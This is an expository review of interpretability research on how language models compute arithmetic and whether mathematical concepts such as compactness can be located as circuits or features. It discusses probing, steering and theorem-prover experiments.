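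Llama's neurons also differ from GPT-J's in a way that may help explain the combining step. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one sum mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number to add. The Clock algorithm needs products of this kind. On plain addition problems, however, both weighted sums in every neuron respond to both numbers, and Feucht and colleagues do not show that the products follow the trigonometric identities.

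Steering gave the most mixed results. The researchers trained probes on plain sums alone to find the circles, then used the directions the probes found to shift the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. On average the answers moved to the intended targets, which is impressive for directions learned on a different task. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and the intervention largely failed on some questions, such as which month is three months after January. For this reason, Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete.

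### How far apart these concepts are

This is the best case so far of a mechanism carrying over from one concept to another, but the concepts are fairly similar. Months, weekdays, hours and numbers all come in a fixed order, and in all four tasks the model has to count forward from a starting point. The questions about hours even use digits. Once the model has turned August into 8, the calculation no longer involves anything specific to months.

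Compactness has no position in a list, and adding six to it makes no sense, so we can infer little from the finding about how a model handles such a concept. Feucht and colleagues did not even test counting backwards or finding the distance between two months, which are much closer to the original task than anything in topology. They also caution that the same mechanism may not exist in other models.

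The geometry of a model's representations can be a poor guide to its mechanisms. Circular number codes did carry over from the toy networks, but with periods suited to decimal numbers. The model did not use the rotation modulo 12 that the toy adder and the circle of months had together suggested. An analyst who stopped at the circle of months would have found a structure that played little part in the addition. The same could easily happen with a geometric structure for a more advanced concept.

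The step from 14 back to February is also less reliable than the addition. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55 per cent when it was larger. If it were rotating around the circle of months, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. When the researchers transferred activations from wrongly answered month questions into plain sums, 63 per cent of the transfers produced the correct total. They did not investigate how the conversion works.

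The weekday results are even stranger because two experiments imply different numberings. Transfers between weekdays and plain sums made sense only if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the same neurons do the adding, because switching them off does so much damage, but they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

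### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found similar pieces in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their method, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's neurons with a more readable component trained to imitate them. They trace how features in this component influence one another, then check the result by intervening on the original model.

For 36 + 59, the tracing showed two paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for the endings 6 and 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The model needs no separate carrying step, because the rough estimate supplies the tens digit as long as its error is less than five. Lindsey and colleagues compare the features that link inputs to sums with lookup tables, and conclude that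 the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The method is valid, but it was not how the model got its answer. The features behind the answer in that conversation were the same as before and showed no sign of the procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned separately to calculate because training rewarded correct predictions.

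The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside explicit addition problems, in tables of astronomical measurements, a column of rising costs and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, and the feature was active at the point where the model had to predict the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

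The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9, but they also feed the multiplication when the context indicates a further step. These contexts are more varied than months and weekdays, though the operation is still addition. The model must first detect that addition is appropriate and find the right numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues do not establish how it does this. Their examples are also drawn from the successful cases, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

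### Moving numbers and combining them

In both GPT-J and Llama 3.1, attention brings the numbers to the final position and neurons combine them there. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (April 2026), Baeumel and colleagues looked for this division of labour by comparing GPT-NeoX-20B, which adds two numbers well, with GPT-2 XL, which cannot. They applied each model's output layer to its intermediate states to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

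In GPT-NeoX-20B, each of the two numbers being added became the top candidate after an attention update in just under half of the sums, but never after an update by neurons. The correct answer emerged after updates by neurons, around layers 35 to 40 for larger sums, and its probability rose sharply in the last of the 44 layers. Replacing the attention output in layer 14 with the output from a subtraction problem reduced the probability of the correct sum by more than 30 per cent. GPT-2 XL did not show a comparable split between attention and neurons.

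The comparison has only one model on each side, and the better one is more than ten times larger, so it can't show that this organisation makes a model good at arithmetic. Size or training data could explain both. The method detects a number only when it is in a form that the output layer can read. In 64 per cent of cases where one of the two numbers appeared, the other did not. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model takes one number as explicit input and gradually transforms the other into the answer. The missing number could also be present in a code such as the helix, which this method might not reveal.

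### When rules amount to an algorithm

Haiku's two paths use a range rule ("near 92") and a remainder rule ("ends in 5"). A range and a remainder can determine a number exactly, and the Chinese remainder account of the toy adder describes an algorithm built from very similar conditions. The type of rule therefore doesn't show whether a model is using an algorithm or a small bag of heuristics. More useful questions are whether later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, whether the same steps serve different problems, and whether the procedure still works beyond the range of its training examples.

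Llama's handling of months gives the strongest evidence of ordered steps. Its conversion step turns a 14 into February even when the 14 came from an unrelated sum, just as one part of a computer program can use a value computed by another. This is more informative than order alone, since every network with layers computes in some order. GPT-J's helix for a + b plays a similar role, although nobody has shown how the model produces it. Haiku's paths run in parallel and then join, which is compatible with an algorithm because the final step needs both results. The evidence suggests that the heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B mostly contribute to the answer separately, though some pass information to later neurons.

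A model can reuse a crude shortcut as easily as a sound procedure. Naganna and colleagues found many of the same heuristic neurons active in prompts written in symbols, words and code. Similarly, *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that when transformers learn both addition and subtraction, they come to use some of the addition circuits for both. Such reuse shows that a component isn't limited to one kind of prompt, but the component may still give wrong answers in all of them.

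The most demanding test is how a model behaves outside its training range, because column addition works for numbers of any length, while a shortcut usually fails beyond some point. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models rely on a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, for example, a model that writes the hundreds digit first must anticipate any carry from the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, which the heuristic does not look at.

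With two numbers, this uncertainty arises only when the neighbouring digits total 9, which happens for 10 per cent of digit pairs. With three numbers, it arises when they total 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens in 20 per cent of cases. Baeumel and colleagues report that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more. It is rightly called a heuristic because its steps, though orderly and applicable to any sum, leave out information that the correct answer sometimes depends on.

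The range test is hard to apply to pretrained models because researchers seldom know which sums were in the training text. An algorithm can also have a limited range, as with an eight-digit pocket calculator or the adder modulo 113, which never has to handle a number above 112. It helps to check whether the errors follow from the procedure's limits. When Llama outputs 114 instead of 14, the error is what one would expect from circles that repeat every 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds place in questions about months, since the totals are always small.

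On this evidence, Llama's shared addition step looks like an algorithm with a limited range, though parts of it remain unexplained. The conversion back to months does not yet qualify as an algorithm. Its accuracy falls from 100 per cent for totals up to 12 to 68 per cent for totals in the second cycle and 31 per cent in the third. A procedure that kept subtracting 12 until the total was small enough should be much more accurate on the larger totals. Haiku's two paths are harder to classify. They give the right answer only while the rough estimate stays within five of the true sum, so whether they are a general method depends on how quickly the estimate gets worse as the numbers grow.

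## Why research-level concepts may resist circuit-level description

Llama's addition step performs a well-defined task, taking two numbers and returning their sum. A circuit for compactness would have no single task of this kind, because mathematicians use the concept in many different arguments. We need to know what handling such a concept well involves before we ask whether a circuit could explain how a model handles it.

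### What it takes to have a mathematical concept

A person or a model has a mathematical concept to the extent that they meet four criteria.

1. They sort cases correctly, including unfamiliar ones.
2. They draw the right inferences once they know that the concept applies.
3. They recognise the concept under different definitions.
4. They use the concept on problems where nobody has suggested it.

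Models can define a concept correctly without being able to apply it reliably. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and Pareto optimality. The definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. But models that had defined a concept correctly still misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example.

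Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. Their study tested GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and used no concepts from pure mathematics, so the failure rates it found are weak evidence about current systems. The argument about exams still applies, because a newer model could also have gaps that no human student has.

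These criteria concern behaviour. For internal states, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) says that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The last condition lets us explain mistakes. Suppose a model treats a non-compact set as compact, and its activations contain the state that normally accompanies compact sets. We could then say that the model misrepresented the set, and wouldn't have to conclude that it lacks the concept of compactness.

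### Three concepts of rising difficulty

We can check whether a small finite group is commutative by testing ab = ba for every pair of elements. A useful consequence of commutativity is that (ab)² = a²b² for all a and b. This property also works as a definition, because cancelling the a on the left and the b on the right of abab = aabb gives ba = ab. Commutativity can also matter in a problem that doesn't mention it. If every element of a group is its own inverse, then ab = (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹ = ba, so the group is commutative.

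Compactness has at least three equivalent definitions in metric spaces, which are sets with a distance between any two points:

- any covering by open sets can be cut down to a finite one, as in the earlier definition
- every sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space
- the space has no missing limit points and, for any given radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover it

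The set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 fails all three definitions of compactness. The open intervals from 1/n to 1 cover the set, but no finite number of them does. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... converges to 0, which is not in the set. Adding the endpoints makes the set compact. The definitions share few words, and the first two are not always equivalent outside metric spaces, so a model that always treated them as synonyms would make mistakes there.

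A standard inference from compactness is that a continuous function on a compact space reaches a maximum. Someone who has the concept will also use it when asked whether there is a triangle of largest area with its corners on a given circle. The possible triples of corners form a compact space and the area varies continuously, so a largest triangle exists.

A class field tower starts from a number field, which is what we get by adding roots such as √−5 to the fractions. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but among numbers of the form a + b√−5, the number 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. A number field's class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Its Hilbert class field is the largest extension that is abelian, meaning that its symmetries commute, and unramified, which roughly means that no prime acquires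 a repeated factor. The tower is built by taking the Hilbert class field, then the Hilbert class field of that, and so on. For √−5 the tower stops after one step, which adds √−1. In 1964 Golod and Shafarevich proved that some towers never stop.

Even the first criterion is hard to apply here, because mathematicians have no general method for telling whether a given tower stops. One inference from an infinite tower is that its fields grow without limit while their root discriminant, a measure of complexity, stays constant. The class field has a second description through the class group, because its symmetries form a copy of that group. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture used towers unprompted on a question about points on a plane.

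The definition of a class field tower uses the concepts of commutativity, fields, primes and symmetries. A circuit for class field towers would presumably depend on how the model handles each of them.

### What resistance could mean

People who say that research-level concepts resist circuit-level description may mean that no circuit exists, that nobody can find the circuit, or that nobody could understand it.

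The whole network counts as a circuit for anything it does, so the claim that no circuit exists is hard to defend literally. A more sensible claim is that no much smaller part of the network is enough to handle a particular concept, such as compactness. Even then, researchers might be able to describe the mechanism in some other way. Barez and colleagues point to studies from the 1990s of recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. Those studies described the networks as finite-state automata, which are machines that move between a finite set of states.

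Finding a circuit means searching through subsets of a model's components. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. Each extra component doubles the number of subsets. The roughly 3,200 neurons that mattered for a single operator in Llama3-8B have about 10^963 subsets, so researchers must use shortcuts, which can miss a circuit that exists.

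Researchers could also find the whole circuit and still face a list of several thousand rules. A description can seem longer or shorter depending partly on the reader's vocabulary. Most people would need a course to understand "largest unramified abelian extension", which a number theorist can read in a moment. An explanation that is too long today might therefore become short once somebody names its parts.

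### Checking a circuit without a table

Nobody can list every argument that involves compactness, so a circuit that accounts for a thousand of them may still fail on the next.

One reply is that researchers can build controlled sets of true and false cases. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025) built one such set in *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs*. They collected 1,216 statements from textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis, and labelled each one true or false. They also compared the models' examples with those in the textbooks. DeepSeek-Math-7B used examples in 66 per cent of its answers, but only 19 per cent of its examples fully matched the textbook's reasoning. These scores are for models available in early 2025.

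For patching, researchers would need pairs of statements that differ in one relevant detail. They could ask, for instance, whether every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum, first with the end points and then without them. The rule that closed and bounded sets are compact gives the right answer in both cases, so researchers would need other pairs for which the rule fails. One example uses the whole numbers, with the distance between any two different numbers set to 1. This space is closed and bounded, but it is not compact because the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on has no convergent subsequence. A researcher can invent many such spaces that no textbook contains.

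Sampling seems good enough for checking a proposed circuit, since most sciences rely on samples, but it helps less with finding one. Analysts needed the complete table of inputs to find the waves that the modular addition network uses, and a few thousand sentences about compactness provide nothing comparable.

### Theorems or computation

Researchers can also build problems backwards from the answer. *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (Rivin, 2026) does this with 3 × 3 integer matrices of determinant 1. Rivin starts from a subgroup whose properties he knows, then scrambles its generating matrices by repeatedly multiplying them together until some entries have about 40 digits. He can compute the answer from the original construction in about a millisecond. A solver sees only the scrambled matrices and must either recognise the structure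 or calculate at length.

Rivin gave the problems to OpenAI's GPT Pro, in its thinking mode, and Google's Gemini. Two of the problems asked which primes p make the subgroup produce every possible matrix modulo p. Both models answered these two correctly. Gemini took about 30 seconds on each, citing a theorem of McLaughlin for one and recognising the symmetry group of an octahedron in the other. GPT took 16 minutes on the first, deriving identities between matrices, and 14 minutes on the second, solving systems of linear equations. The prompts named no theorems, so Gemini used these ideas unprompted. The correct answers alone would not have shown that the models took different approaches.

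A harder problem was to find the subgroup's index, the number of its cosets. GPT worked for 152 minutes and computed a candidate with the formula that gives the right answer. It could not prove that the subgroup contained all the matrices the formula assumes, and answered "DON'T KNOW". Rivin considers this good judgement, although his own scoring counted it as wrong. He concedes that the model may simply have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Gemini stopped with an internal error.

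The two models differed most on 2 × 2 matrices, for which standard algorithms exist. GPT used those algorithms to solve the problems in under ten minutes and exposed a mistake in Rivin's answer key, while Gemini failed after more than two hours. Rivin infers that GPT, unlike Gemini, can fall back on first principles when no theorem fits.

The experiment tested two models on roughly one problem per family, so it is weak evidence about how either model usually reasons. GPT also had Python available, and an internal error may have more to do with the service than with the model's mathematical ability. The experiment is most useful as a method, because it can supply any number of labelled cases even where no general solution exists.

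### One concept in many arguments

An addition circuit does much the same thing every time, but mathematicians use compactness in proofs that a maximum exists, in arguments about sequences, and in logic, where the compactness theorem concerns sets of sentences. A model might use a different mechanism for each of these uses. If so, researchers could explain every mechanism without finding anything that could be called a compactness circuit.

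Findings about existing circuits give this worry some support. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts circuits from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components were consistent for a given task but overlapped heavily with circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent. The paper concludes that whole components are too coarse to isolate a mechanism, while single neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

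However, one feature could feed many circuits. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a feature serves partly as a concept when it tracks one thing under many descriptions. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present, which distinguishes it from a feature for famous landmarks in general. When researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model generated responses identifying itself as the bridge.

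If activating a feature made a model bring up compactness in every conversation, that would show only that the feature affects which words the model uses. A better test of whether it represents the concept would use problems that never mention the word. Researchers could swap the feature's activation between a compact and a non-compact case, then check whether the model's answers about maxima, convergent subsequences and finite covers all change. If only the answers about maxima changed, the feature would represent something narrower than compactness.

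Geiger and colleagues make the same point about a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child fails on a pair of arrows, the internal state that explained the earlier successes represents sameness only within a limited domain.

The possibility of a shared feature weakens the argument that no common mechanism exists. It does less to address the concern that a circuit-level description would be too long, since the model may still use many different circuits to turn the feature into a step of a proof.

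### Several explanations for one network

Even in a tiny network, thousands of different explanations may pass every standard test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute this as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The study enumerates the network's circuits and finds 85 that reproduce the network's answers perfectly. These circuits have an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

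The number of explanations grew with network size. Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000, although training one network on up to four tasks at once reduced it. Neither choosing the smallest circuit nor starting with candidate algorithms and searching for them in the network narrowed the explanations to one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which two internal nodes both copy the input:

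A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

If we delete B, A still gives the right output, and vice versa. Either node alone looks like the whole circuit, and both candidates are equally small. But if we set A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which could not happen if the circuit contained only B. More varied interventions can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, though nobody knows which interventions would be enough in large networks.

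A deeper problem affects causal abstraction, the theory behind many of these tests. An analyst proposes an algorithm, finds a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate quantities, swaps activations between inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will align any network with any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, flexible maps aligned language models that had random, untrained weights with an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and the models passed 100 per cent of the swap tests.

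Most researchers avoid this result by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. But this assumes that networks encode the relevant quantities linearly, and Sutter and colleagues point out that causal abstraction does not require that assumption. If a network encoded compactness nonlinearly, linear maps might miss it, while unrestricted maps would find it in any network.

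The best reply comes from Geiger and colleagues. They accept that a contrived map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new cases. To test an explanation involving the concept of compactness, an analyst could fit the map on intervals and discs, then try it on spaces of functions. A map that merely memorised the original cases should fail there. This seems right, and it lets researchers reject bad explanations without first proving that only one good explanation exists.

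Results from pretrained models are mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be almost equally faithful to the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues suggest that such circuits may still implement the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using inputs that varied in how common their words were. The circuits looked different, but parts of one worked on the inputs used to find another. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

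By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found under different but defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable. The two findings are compatible because one team varied the words in a simple task and the other varied the analysis. Together, they mean that researchers can't tell whether two circuits share a mechanism by comparing their parts. They must test this by swapping one circuit for the other.

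*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) adds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident. Nobody appears to have tested whether this also holds in mathematics. If it does, explanations would be least likely to be unique on problems at the edge of a model's ability, which are often the problems that interest mathematicians most.

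Non-uniqueness also occurs in simpler tasks, as the dispute over traces and cosets showed, so it does not by itself set advanced mathematics apart. But researchers could test precise predictions from each account in that dispute, and they would have fewer ways to test accounts of compactness.

### Recognising what a network has learned

Park's point that only people who knew Fourier analysis could have read the modular adder matters for compactness too, even though mathematicians already understand that concept. Everyone who studied the adder already understood addition, but they needed a different piece of mathematics to recognise how the network encoded it. An analyst who knows all three definitions of compactness has no comparable guess about what its encoding would look like.

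Unsupervised methods, such as sparse autoencoders, partly avoid this problem because they can flag structure before anyone has a hypothesis about it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) introduces an algorithm that estimates whether two models share a mechanism without interpreting either one, and tests it on toy and pretrained models. If several models that reason well about compactness shared an unexplained mechanism that weaker models lacked, researchers would have a good reason to study it.

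Analysts would still have to work out what a flagged structure was. Park lists what mathematicians ask about an unfamiliar object, including what its symmetries are, what stays the same when it changes, and which examples are typical. Analysts could ask the same questions about the structure by changing the inputs one at a time and seeing which changes don't affect it. The lack of a ready-made theory makes recognition slow and uncertain, but it is not evidence that the structure is unreadable.

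## Whether mathematical concepts can be located as features

Analysts might be able to find where a model represents compactness without explaining everything the model does with it. This would achieve less than recovering a circuit, but it would still be useful. They could watch the feature while the model writes a proof to see when the concept becomes active, or check whether a proof that never mentions compactness depends on it.

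To show that they have located a concept as a feature, analysts need evidence of four things.

1. Readout: they can tell from the activations whether the concept applies.
2. Specificity: the feature responds to the concept itself, and not to something that usually accompanies it.
3. Stability: the feature responds in the same way when the wording or notation changes.
4. Causal effect: changing the feature changes the model's reasoning in the way the concept implies.

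Suppose a direction is active on most textbook passages about compact spaces. It may track only the word "compact", in which case it will be inactive when a passage says only that every sequence has a convergent subsequence. It may track the style of topology textbooks, in which case it will be just as active on passages about connected spaces. Or it may track compactness perfectly but have no influence on what the model writes.

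Readout is the easiest of the four to test, so it is often the only one researchers report. Researchers partly checked the specificity of the subgroup probes in toy networks by comparing subgroups with random subsets of the same size, but many probes have no such control.

### A perfect probe with two explanations

A probe can have perfect accuracy and still show very little. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, which they took to require deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations), respectively. They trained a probe to identify the kind of reasoning required from the activations at the end of each question. The probe made no mistakes at layer 32 of 40.

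But each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so the probe could get every label right by recognising the dataset. The deductive questions came with passages of text, for example, and the abductive ones had two possible answers instead of four. A probe trained to name the dataset also made no mistakes. The team then removed whatever a linear formula could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

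Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3 represented deduction well. The labels for dataset and kind of reasoning are equivalent here, so removing all linear information about one also removes it about the other. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may discard genuine signal, and they leave for future work a more informative test that would remove only the number of options and the response length. Their experiment shows that the probe isn't evidence of specificity, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that the probe detects format.

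The team also tested for a causal effect on up to 15 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Pushing the activations from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40 per cent of the answers. Pushes of the same size in random directions corrected 31.7 per cent on average, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

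A probe for compactness could instead detect the difference between topology and algebra texts if the compact examples came from topology textbooks and the others from algebra textbooks. Using pairs of statements that differ in only one relevant detail would avoid this.

### Clusters of solutions that share an approach

Researchers can also look for structure without choosing a concept in advance. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) had eight open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solve the same 3,800 problems. The problems came from five sources and ranged from grade-school word problems to competition questions.

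The team ran each solution back through the model that wrote it. For every module, they recorded how large the activations were and how strongly the model's predictions depended on the module's weights. An algorithm then grouped solutions with similar profiles, without any information about their topics. It produced 225 clusters across the 40 combinations of model and source.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, judged whether the five solutions nearest each cluster's centre shared an approach, such as checking cases one by one or isolating a single unknown. At least four had to follow the same specific approach, and a label that merely restated the topic didn't count. The judges accepted 82 and 77 per cent of the clusters, compared with 6 and 11 per cent of control groups drawn at random from other clusters. These figures probably overstate the clusters' coherence a little,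 because five solutions near a centre will resemble one another more than five random ones do.

Topics explained the clusters poorly. In the two competition-level sources, a single topic accounted for more than 70 per cent of the solutions in only 1 of 86 clusters. Across all five sources, one topic passed that threshold in 36.9 per cent of the clusters. When the team clustered the same solutions by their vocabulary, the figure was 81.8 per cent, so the activations contain structure that the words alone do not show.

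The team then asked the models to solve the same problem by different approaches. Across the eight models, the solutions to 60 to 96 per cent of the problems fell into more than one cluster. When the team only reworded the problem, 70 to 84 per cent of the solutions stayed in their original cluster in seven of the models, compared with 48 per cent in Mistral-7B. Seven of the eight models therefore met both of the team's criteria.

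The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the one for approach is a share of problems and the one for wording is a share of solutions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28 per cent of the solutions to reworded problems changed cluster. Each problem had two rewordings, so between 28 and 56 per cent of problems had at least one change. For changes of approach, the figure was 64 per cent of problems. Approach still matters more than wording, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the two percentages.

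The clusters are fairly stable under rewording, but they are not features. The profiles record how active each module is but not the direction of its activations, so they do not show what the module represents. Goudarzi and colleagues also note that they identified no circuits and that their intervention changed the prompt, not the network. All the problems are at school or competition level.

An approach also differs from a concept. If the same pattern held in topology, proofs that use compactness would fall into several clusters. One might contain arguments that extract a convergent subsequence, and another might contain arguments that reduce infinitely many conditions to finitely many. Both would probably include proofs that don't use compactness. This would support the worry that no single mechanism handles the concept, though the approaches might be more reusable features for researchers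 to look for.

### Steering theorem provers

Theorem provers are convenient for causal tests because a computer checks whether each proof is correct. In *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, Kirtania and Iyer (2025) worked with three models of about 7 billion parameters that write proofs in formal languages such as Lean. They collected about 7,400 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair described the same proof step, but one also included informal reasoning in English.

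The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt to get a direction in activation space, then added it to the activations in late layers while the models wrote proofs. They tested the models on 244 competition problems from the miniF2F benchmark and 657 problems from PutnamBench, which draws on a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates.

| Model | miniF2F | miniF2F, steered | PutnamBench | PutnamBench, steered |
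|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 26.6% | 28.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| InternLM2 7B | 28.7% | 32.4% | 4 of 657 | 4 of 657 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% | 6 of 657 | 7 of 657 |

The best result from steering is a net gain of about 44 theorems on miniF2F, while Llemma gained about four. The size of the gain seems to depend heavily on how the model searches for a proof. When the researchers compared layers using another search procedure, the steered StepProver reached only 49.5 to 51.6 per cent. Steering had almost no effect on PutnamBench.

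Kirtania and Iyer also tested random directions and concluded that they could not account for the improvement, so their own direction does seem to have a specific effect. But it represents the presence of informal reasoning, which is a way of working rather than a mathematical concept. The models sometimes found a valid proof even when their written informal reasoning was wrong, and steering caused some new failures.

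Strengthening a feature for compactness should sometimes make a model fail. For instance, the model might treat an open interval as compact and claim that every continuous function on it has a maximum. To show that the feature represents the concept, researchers would need to predict such errors and then produce them, rather than look for a higher success rate.

### The same theorem in different words

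If a prover represented a theorem's content independently of its wording, equivalent statements should be about equally easy for it to prove. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting all 488 problems in the miniF2F benchmark into 5 to 15 versions each, with a Lean certificate that every version was equivalent to the original.

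Given eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 78.4 per cent of the original statements in the validation half of the benchmark, but 71.1 per cent when given randomly chosen rewrites instead. In the test half, its success rate fell only from 61.7 to 59.7 per cent. Developers use the validation half to choose between versions of a model, so the larger drop there suggests that the model depends partly on the forms of statement favoured during its selection.

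Success rates on single theorems changed much more than the averages. For some theorems, the prover failed in all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewritten version. This variation can be useful, since dividing 64 attempts among eight versions of each theorem raised the success rate on the test half from 66.8 to 68.8 per cent.

But logically equivalent statements can differ in difficulty. A person might also struggle to prove an inequality rearranged into an ugly form, while still understanding the concepts in it. The drop therefore isn't clear evidence that the prover lacks a stable representation. Olejniczak and colleagues measured only whether the proofs succeeded, and mostly tested provers that don't reason at length before answering.

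These pairs, each made up of a theorem and its rewrite, would be very useful for testing whether features are stable. If a feature were active on the original theorem but not on the rewrite, it would be tracking something narrower than the mathematics. If it were active on both and the model still failed to prove one of them, the fault would probably lie in a later step. Compactness would be a harder case, because its definitions in terms of open covers and convergent subsequences differ far more than two arrangements of an inequality.

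### Detecting an unsolvable problem and saying so

A model can also represent a mathematical property without acting on it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) examined whether models recognise that a problem has no solution. It used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 altered versions that lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. One contradictory problem was to count the licence plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, with the added requirement that the two letters be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170.

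The team trained two probes on the activations of seven models as the models wrote their solutions. The knowledge probe predicted whether a problem was unsolvable, and the verbalization probe predicted whether the model would treat it as unsolvable. On the licence plate problem, the knowledge probe correctly predicted that it was unsolvable, and the verbalization probe correctly predicted that Llama would answer it anyway.

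The team also steered four of the models along the probes' directions to try to make them decline unsolvable problems. In the table, a probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cosine of 1 would mean the two probes found the same direction, and 0 would mean their directions were at right angles.

| Model | Knowledge probe | Verbalization probe | Cosine | Steering changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
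| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | No |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | Yes |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | Yes |

In Gemma and Llama, steering moved the activations along the intended directions, but the models did not decline more problems. Both of Gemma's probes were more accurate than those for the smaller Qwen model, where steering worked, so a probe's accuracy does not reliably show whether a direction has any causal effect.

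Strong steering at every token also made the smaller Qwen model decline between 60 and 80 per cent of solvable problems, up from 1 per cent. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem avoided most of this increase.

Xiros and colleagues conclude that the models represent whether a problem is solvable separately from what they will say about it. The cosines between the probes' directions support this only moderately, because two probes trained for the same property on different samples can also have different directions. The different effects of steering and prompting are stronger evidence.

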